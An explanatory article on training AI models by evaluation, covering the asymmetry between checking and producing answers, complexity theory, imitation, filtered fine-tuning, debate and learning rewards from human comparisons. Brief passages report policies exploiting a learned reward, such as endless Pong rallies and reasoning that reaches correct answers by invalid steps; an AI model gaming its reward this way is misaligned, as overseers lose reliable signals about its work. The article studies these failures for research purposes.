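# Training AI by evaluation: imitation, reward modelling and debate where checking an answer is easier than producing it

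## The asymmetry between checking and producing, and three ways to supervise a model

Training by evaluation refers to machine-learning methods in which a model learns from judgements of its own answers, instead of only copying answers that people wrote. These methods rely on the fact that judging a result often takes less effort than producing it. A test suite runs in seconds on a program that took a day to write, and most readers can tell whether a summary is clear or muddled faster than they could write a clear one. Developers of large language models (systems that generate text, such as ChatGPT and Claude) rely on these methods in the later stages of training.

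In factoring, we can count how much more work it takes to find an answer than to check it. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Finding the factors from 8,051 alone by trial division, the schoolbook method, means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one leaves no remainder. This takes 23 divisions, since 83 is the 23rd prime. The gap widens fast with longer numbers. A computer can multiply two 50-digit primes in an instant, but to find them from their product by trial division, it would have to go through at least $10^{46}$ primes.

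The count of 23 applies only to trial division, though. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it directly as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). How much harder it is to produce an answer than to check it depends on the best known method for producing it, and someone may find a better one.

### Showing, judging, and judging an argument

The model in training is called the *policy* or generator. Formally, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. For a language model, that history is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. A *demonstration* is an example of the task done well, usually by a person, for the policy to copy. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error to raise that number. The policy makes an attempt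 and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable. The *judge* is the person or model whose evaluation decides the reward. A *verifier* is any procedure, programmed or learned, that scores whether an answer is correct. For example, a program can verify that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, classifies tasks by what a person can do with them, which determines the kind of supervision they need. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and the model learns these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but the person can still judge the result. The paper's example is a robot doing a backflip with controls that correspond to nothing in a human body.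 People can see whether the robot landed on its feet, even though hardly any of them could steer it through the flip. For these tasks, a person judges the model's attempts, and the model learns the behaviour from those judgements through reinforcement learning (RL).

On some tasks, a person still cannot judge reliably even with the answer in front of them, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the flaw too subtle to notice. Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* for these tasks. Two models argue for opposing answers, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and the person decides which model won. The person judges an argument about the answer instead of having to judge the answer unaided.

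RL needs far more attempts than people have time to judge. *Reward modelling* avoids this problem. People evaluate a sample of the policy's outputs, a second network (the *reward model*) learns to predict their evaluations, and its predictions serve as the reward for the remaining outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, describes this as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns from the user, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns through RL.

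The division matters because of the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result, such as which moves won a game of Go. A person who gives demonstrations must already have solved this problem, since they need to know roughly which actions are good. Leike and colleagues noted that, for this reason, policies that follow a user's demonstrations do not usually end up far better than people. A person who only evaluates outcomes can leave the problem to the RL algorithm, so the method does not limit the policy to the person's own skill, as long as the person can still recognise a good result.

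### The assumption and its exception

That proviso is one of two assumptions that Leike and colleagues set out. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The second is that, for many of the tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Either assumption can fail on its own. If the reward model learns the user's intentions incorrectly, easy evaluation will not correct the error. If judging a task takes as much skill as doing it, the user can train the policy only on tasks they could have demonstrated, and reward modelling loses much of its advantage. Leike and colleagues based both assumptions largely on intuition and said that success was not guaranteed.

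They allowed "easier" to mean requiring less labour or effort, requiring fewer insights, or being less difficult in the technical sense of computational complexity theory. Checking can be easier in one of these senses but not in another. A student may follow in an afternoon a proof whose central idea took somebody years to find, so checking it takes much less insight than producing it did. An auditor who re-adds a ledger line by line needs no insight, but may spend as many hours as the bookkeeper did. When a study reports that checking is easier than producing, it helps to ask which sense it measured.

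Leike and colleagues admitted an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, yes-or-no questions above all. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime and the policy answers "no". The bare word gives the judge nothing to work with. To find out whether it is right, the judge has to settle the question from scratch, which is the very task the policy had. (A verifier's own output is often just a yes or a no as well, but that is a different matter. The exception concerns tasks where the *answer* is a single word, so that judging it and producing it come to the same work.)

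Leike and colleagues' solution is to ask for an explanation along with the answer. "No, because it is 83 × 97" takes one multiplication to check. This seems to work for this question, but it now depends on explanations being easier to check than to produce, and they claim only that this is typically true. Complexity theory also gives examples of true answers for which nobody knows a short explanation.

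### P, NP and the price of search

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input, usually in the worst case. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, which roughly means quickly, if its number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a *witness*, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

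The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each of a form like "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and the question is whether some assignment of values meets every condition. A proposed assignment can be checked by reading down the list, but the obvious way to find one is to try all $2^n$ assignments, about $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 100. If no assignment works, the obvious evidence is the full list of failed assignments, so an explanation of a "no" answer may be no easier to check than the search was to run.

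Everything in P is also in NP, because a problem that an algorithm can solve quickly needs no witness. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether everything in NP is also in P. Most complexity theorists work on the assumption that the classes differ. In *The Future of Facts*, a study of this asymmetry in language models, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) wrote, with P versus NP as the background, that finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. That overstates what anyone has shown, because a proof that even one problem in NP lies outside P would settle the question.

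Until October 2026, many results about how long search takes rested on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. Better algorithms might reduce $c$, but the running time would still grow exponentially. The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own the next day in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies' models found algorithms that count all the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. A simpler proof had appeared by late November, and Cook (2026) reports on it in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

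The discovery is a good example of the asymmetry. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (fragments of text) and no human input. Both companies then had formal versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. People still had to do some of the checking, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the intended one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

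Both algorithms run in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

and the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of $n$, which is all a refutation requires. It gets there very slowly. Leaving aside the constant that the $O$ hides, and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about $0.97n$ for a million variables and still $0.66n$ for $2^{100}$ variables.

Once the constants are included, the algorithms have no practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's better version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the "conditions" above), which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimated that the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT at about $2^{2.2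 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, which a reworked version lowered to $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. By comparison, the observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Better constants alone would not make the algorithm practical. In a simplified model of the running time, Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

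The theoretical consequences are real but narrower than the headline suggests. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), pointed out that the new method does nothing for Subset Sum (do some of these $n$ numbers add up to a given target?) or for the Travelling Salesman problem. The best algorithms for those still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps. One can translate either problem into 3-SAT, but the translation creates so many extra variables that the small saving disappears. A further observation, which Fortnow credits to Bernardo Subercaseaux, does apply to NP at large. If a standard theoretical computer, the multitape Turing machine, can check a witness in $T$ steps, then a machine without the witness can settle the question in

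$$2^{O(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T})}$$

steps. Trying every possible witness could take on the order of $2^T$. This is a bound on the price of search in terms of the price of checking, and the discount is again slight.

Results that assumed ETH have lost their support, but they have not been shown to be false, and many need only a small amendment. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) returned to an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with it. One example of an amended result concerns colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. ETH ruled out any algorithm for this problem whose exponent grows more slowly than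 the number of points $n$. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of $n$ to any fixed power below 1, such as $n^{0.99}$.

Worst-case search for 3-SAT still appears to take nearly exponential time, while checking an assignment remains easy. The claim about search is a conjecture and could still be disproved, as a similar one was in October 2026 after standing for a quarter of a century.

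### Why the analogy stops at the human judge

Irving and colleagues used these classes to compare three kinds of supervision, replacing the human with a fast algorithm $H$. If $H$ answers a question $q$ directly, the class is P, which they matched with learning from a person's own answers. If a model may search for a witness $x$ and $H$ only has to check it, the class is NP, which they matched with RL. Debate corresponds to a larger class, PSPACE. They described these matches as "analogies only", and there are good reasons to treat them that way.

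The argument assumes that $H$ does not make mistakes. By the definition of NP, no witness for a false claim passes the check, whereas human judges often approve wrong answers. This matters under RL because training raises the probability of whatever wins approval, sound or not. The argument also assumes the model has unlimited computing power, so it shows what a judge's supervision would permit, but not what training will find. Finally, complexity theory describes the worst case as inputs grow without limit. A policy that writes code or summaries handles inputs of ordinary size and mostly ordinary difficulty, where patterns from earlier examples may lead it to a good answer with little search. Refuting ETH therefore does little to change the case for training by evaluation.

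Much of what people judge is not a search problem. Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps between generating and verifying. A factual gap is the difference between recalling and recognising: a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital when asked. They suggest this is partly because verifying usually means choosing between two words, while generating means choosing a whole sequence from the full vocabulary. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and being able to write it. Researchers can test a judge of factual or computational answers against a ground truth, but aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, so the training signal for it can be only as good as the taste of whoever supplies it.

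## Imitation, and imitation of answers that passed a check

### Copying demonstrations

The simplest way to train a policy is to have it copy somebody who can already do the task. A developer collects pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a question or situation and $y$ is what the demonstrator did about it. The developer then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning, and for language models the usual name is supervised fine-tuning. When $y$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss on that one demonstration is

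$$-\frac{1}{n}\Big(\ln \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\ln \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\dots+\ln \pi_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})\Big),$$

and training minimises its average over all the demonstrations. This is the loss that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, sets out for behaviour cloning. The policy predicts each token of the demonstration from the question and the tokens before it. The less probability it gave to the token the demonstrator used, the larger the loss.

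Imitation needs no reward and no trial and error. A demonstration can also convey what is hard to write down as a rule. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But as Leike and colleagues described, somebody has to be able to do the task and know roughly which actions matter.

The loss also ignores how much a mistake matters. Suppose a demonstration reads "the boss moved the meeting to Tuesday". If the policy gives "moved" a probability of 0.1 and "shifted" 0.9, that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the sum. If it gives "Tuesday" 0.1 and "Thursday" 0.9, that token also adds 2.3, though only this error sends people to the meeting on the wrong day. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism of training on human-written summaries, and adds that the objective rewards a model for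 putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

An experiment with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, gives an idea of how much this matters. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained two networks to imitate the same expert, a program that chooses each move by simulating 10,000 games. One network learned to predict the move the expert chose. The other learned to match the share of simulations the expert had spent on each move, so it was penalised only slightly for confusing two moves of similar strength. The networks missed the expert's move about equally often, 47.0% and 47.7% of the time. But the network trained on simulation shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other.

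A further problem appears when a policy acts for many steps in a row. In training it always continues from a point the demonstrator reached, but in use it continues from wherever its own actions have led. A policy that learned to drive by imitation and drifts towards the verge may have no demonstration to draw on, because the demonstrator never drifted. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound, which is that a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the expert's situations can average as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. For example, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, a policy that always recovers from its mistakes would average 0.1 mistakes per run. A policy that errs at every later step once it has made one mistake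 would average about 5.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the policy reached. It then adds those answers to the data and retrains the policy. Mistakes grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, as long as the expert could recover from any one wrong action with few further mistakes. But the expert has to stay available throughout training.

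Later theoretical results are more favourable to plain imitation in some settings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with a logarithmic loss, the number of demonstrations a policy needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The result requires the total reward to stay within a fixed range, and the class of policies to contain the expert's policy without being too complex. Their small text-generation experiments mostly supported this, though less clearly than their tests on control tasks. But in continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

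### Copying only what passed a check

So far, every training example has come from an expert who could already produce it, so the asymmetry between checking and producing has played no part. To use it, a developer can let the policy write its own demonstrations. The developer samples several answers to each question from the current policy, discards those that fail a verifier, and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. The improved policy then answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats. This is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. If $\hat u(x,y)$ is the verifier's score and $\tau$ is the pass mark, each round looks for

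$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[\hat u(x,y)\ge\tau]\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the others. Nobody has to know how to solve the problems. It is enough that the policy solves them sometimes and that the verifier can tell when it has.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this to step-by-step reasoning. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only about ten worked examples of the reasoning. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. The model learned nothing from questions it got wrong, so they added a step called rationalization, in which they showed the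 model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. They then trained on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt.

On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR it scored 72.5%, or 68.8% without rationalization. A fine-tuned GPT-3, thirty times larger, scored 73.0%. On grade-school word problems, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%, which is low by later standards but almost double what fine-tuning on answers alone achieved.

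STaR's weakness is that its verifier checks only the final answer. On a five-option question, a blind guess passes a fifth of the time, and the model then trains on whatever reasoning preceded it. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose "reasoning" was only an assertion that the answer fitted the question. Sampling more varied attempts made things worse, because more of them reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless. They expected particular trouble with yes-or-no questions, where a guess passes half the time. Leike and colleagues had made an exception for these questions.

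Filtered imitation also resembles RL. If each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, the standard policy-gradient update makes each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward, so wrong answers contribute nothing, just as when they are filtered out. Zelikman and colleagues therefore described STaR as an approximation to RL.

*Expert iteration*, an older method that inspired STaR, finds better answers by search instead of by filtering. Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to play Hex about as well as the search program it was copying, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves. The steered search beat the plain one in 97% of games, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. A new network could then imitate the steered search, and so on. The final program, which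 started from only the rules, beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion. The easy check here is the result of each simulated game, which the rules determine immediately.

Filtered imitation is still used. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather-reporting agents, uses it both alone and as a first stage before RL. The developers kept an attempt only if its answer received full marks and the server had logged a call to the tool that the question required, which excluded answers the model gave without consulting the tool. They kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with the fewest execution errors, then the fewest turns, then the shortest text. A 4-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 31.7% of its attempts and a 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0%, so the larger model started with more examples to learn from.

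The examples can also come from a different model. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trained a smaller model to write a test input that distinguishes two candidate programs. A large model made the attempts, running the code showed which ones had worked, and the smaller model learned from about 60,000 of the successes.

### How much a filter helps

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of what the filter gains. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of policy $\pi$'s answers. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. For a filter, the weight is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Reweighting the policy gives a new distribution over answers,

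$$\pi[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

and the *generation-verification gap* is the resulting rise in average quality:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,g) = J(\pi[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(\pi).$$

The name is slightly misleading, since the gap does not compare a model's score at checking with its score at answering. The gap depends on the policy as much as on the verifier. If a policy always gives the same answer to a question, there is no gap, however good the verifier is, because the verifier has no other answers to choose from.

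A policy that is already right 99% of the time cannot have a gap above 0.01. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the most that anyone could have gained:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(\pi,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi[w(\hat u_g)]}[u(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)]}{U_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)]}\right],$$

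where $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality.

Suppose a policy gets a question right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are right. The gap is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and the relative gap is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. If fine-tuning then copies the accepted answers faithfully, the policy's accuracy rises to about 50%.

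A second round helps less if the verifier repeats its errors. The policy now produces 500 right answers in 1,000. If the verifier's errors were independent from one round to the next, it would accept 450 of the right answers and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers would be 90%. In practice, it accepts particular wrong answers because it misses particular flaws, and the policy has just learned to produce more answers with those flaws. In the extreme case, the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer and the policy copies the accepted answers exactly. Every answer then passes in the second round, accuracy stays at 50% and the gap is zero.

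Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and one of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds and tracked how often at least one of many sampled answers was right. This figure did not fall when the verifier used the true answers, but it fell when the verifier was a larger, fallible model, because on some questions the trained model settled on wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

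A verifier can also help without any training. In *best-of-N*, the policy produces $N$ answers and the user keeps the one the verifier scores highest. At a 10% success rate, the chance that 16 independent answers include at least one right one is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, which is the accuracy a perfect verifier would give. The verifier in the example accepts at least one of the 16 answers 96% of the time, but an accepted answer has only a 50% chance of being right, so choosing among the accepted answers at random gives about 48% accuracy. Sampling more answers cannot raise this above 50%.

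The 81% also depends on every question having the same 10% chance of a right answer per sample. If the policy always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, 16 samples contain a right answer for only 10% of questions. Real policies fall in between. On the easier problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model's single most likely answer was right 57% of the time, while its samples included a right answer for 90% of problems. Choosing with a verifier's help reached 71%, still 19 points below what the samples made possible.

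Best-of-N takes $N$ times as much compute to generate each answer, so developers often *distil* it, training the policy to give in one attempt the kind of answer that would otherwise take $N$ attempts and a verifier. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the answers the verifier selected. This pushes the policy to cover every kind of selected answer, whereas RL is better at avoiding failures but may drop some good solutions. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an objective that balances the two. Results from fine-tuning on a model's own successes can be noisy. In the geometry study, one run reached 60.1% on the easier problems and a repeat with a different random seed reached 55.7%, so a gain of a few points in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

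### Learning the check from demonstrations

Sometimes a developer has good examples but no verifier. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) train a verifier alongside the policy. This second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's, and RL rewards the policy for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Since the policy trains in situations it reached by itself, it can learn to recover from its mistakes. On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one simple reaching task. GAIL generally saves demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the simulator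 as training the expert by RL had taken.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, applied the idea to language models that reason before they answer. Their judge receives only the final answer and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set. This probability is the policy's only reward. On four-digit multiplication, the method performed as well as training with a direct check of correctness. On a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, it did better than training with the direct check when the judge was large enough, but only after training for longer. Plain imitation of the reference answers reached about 45% on the puzzle.

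In multiplication, all the reference answers are correct and each question has only one correct answer, so resembling the references is the same as being right. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for research grants from their titles alone. Scientists had more trouble telling its abstracts from real ones than they had with abstracts from leading commercial models. In this task, the judge rewards an abstract for looking like one that won funding, and an abstract can look like that without describing research worth doing.

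## Learning a reward from human comparisons

The judge in adversarial imitation needs good examples to compare with the policy's work. For some tasks nobody can supply such examples, but people can still recognise a good attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for such tasks by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. Researchers call this combination of reward modelling and RL *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and developers later applied it to language models.

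Other researchers had already tried parts of this method on smaller problems. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people watched a program play Tetris and rewarded or punished its moves. The program learned to predict these signals and made the moves with the highest predicted reward. By its third game, it cleared more than 50 lines on average. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later version with a deep network outperformed the people who trained it.

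Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked the expert only to rank each new attempt against the best one so far. A couple of dozen rankings produced competent policies on two small test problems. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short clips, which are easier to assess than whole attempts. In their experiments, however, a program simulated the expert. Christiano and colleagues scaled these ideas up to deep networks, human judges and much more complex behaviour.

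### Act, compare, fit

The method runs three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy acts in a simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward the reward model predicts. The second takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. The policy therefore keeps training against the current reward model while new comparisons come in.

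In the experiments, a clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical question. They could pick either clip, call a tie or say they could not tell. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the policy had got into the situation. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they played it for five minutes.

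The reward model gives a number to every step of a clip. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of these numbers over the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If $R_1$ is 2 and $R_2$ is 1, the formula gives 73%. Sums of 12 and 11 also give 73%, since only the difference matters.

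When the difference is large enough, the formula predicts that people almost never choose the worse clip. In practice, people make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708, or about 71%.

The reward model then trains on the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\mu_1\ln\hat P-\mu_2\ln(1-\hat P)$ for each comparison. The weights $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ are (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. With a prediction of 0.708, the possible answers give these losses:

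| The person's answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| First clip is better | −ln 0.708 ≈ 0.35 |
| Second clip is better | −ln 0.292 ≈ 1.23 |
| Tie | average of the two ≈ 0.79 |
| Can't tell | none, since the comparison is left out |

Training adjusts the rewards to reduce these losses. A vote for the first clip raises its sum relative to the second's, and a vote for the second does the reverse. A tie pulls the sums together, because its loss is lowest (ln 2, or about 0.69) when they are equal. The 10% assumption also limits the effect of a mistaken vote. If the sums differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is about 3, compared with about 10 without the assumption.

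Each comparison is between whole clips, so it doesn't identify which moment made one clip better. The reward model can learn this only from many comparisons, as the same kinds of moment recur in the preferred clips.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also used the models to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

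Wilson and colleagues had found that choosing queries actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues worked on larger tasks, and when they removed parts of their method one at a time, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. Reward models disagree about a pair when they are unsure about it, but resolving that uncertainty may not improve the policy. They suggested estimating how useful each answer would be, an idea they credited to Akrour and colleagues, but left this for later work.

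More recent theory supports asking about outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a policy that chooses among $m$ candidate answers to one prompt. The number of comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to $m-1$ if each comparison pairs an answer drawn from the current policy with a random alternative, and in proportion to $m(m-1)/2$ if both answers are random. With ten candidate answers, these factors are 9 and 45.

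### What the policies learned

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the policy and used only to measure its performance. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped episodes from ending early when a robot fell over, since either could have revealed the task. For comparison, they ran ordinary RL on the true reward and also ran their own method with a program that answered every question according to the true reward.

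On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary RL, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a task with a walking robot called Ant, where they worked better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the method did slightly better than RL on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

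The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. Policies trained on the program's answers matched or nearly matched ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, but never on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. Policies trained on human answers often did about as well as those trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. On Qbert, the human-trained policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the human-trained policy beat ordinary RL. Passing other cars by random exploration is difficult, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards passing them. The human results are less certain than the others because each comes from a single run.

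The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this as 900 bits of feedback. Irving and colleagues later used the backflip as their example of a task that people can judge but not perform. A second robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught a policy to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers judged these three behaviours themselves and had no true reward to measure against, so the evidence comes from videos of the results.

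The method needed very little human time. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of clips cover at most 275,000 of the policy's 50 million steps, or about 0.5%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### Why people have to keep answering

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips showed only the behaviour of an untrained policy, so a reward model fitted to them captured only part of the true reward. Once the policy improved, it maximised this partial reward in situations that no person had judged.

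The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. In the main robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons used behaviour from an untrained policy, and the rest were collected during training at a gradually falling rate. In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave new behaviour more weight. A policy can still exploit errors in its reward model, but people have a chance to see the exploit and judge it worse than the alternative.

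Developers of language models follow similar advice. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, writes that teams prefer to compare answers from the model in training, or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, collected their comparisons in 14 stages. Lambert adds that the need for such data is not well documented. The data is also expensive: a small contract with a vendor may cost around $500,000 for weekly batches over six weeks.

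### Comparisons or scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from, using a second reward model that they trained to predict the true total reward of each clip, which a program supplied. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

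A program supplied perfect scores, so the test did not measure how consistent human judgements are. The evidence on that consistency is the researchers' own experience of collecting judgements.

Clip length also matters. Judges needed some time to understand what was happening, so very short clips wasted their effort. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time began to rise in proportion to clip length.

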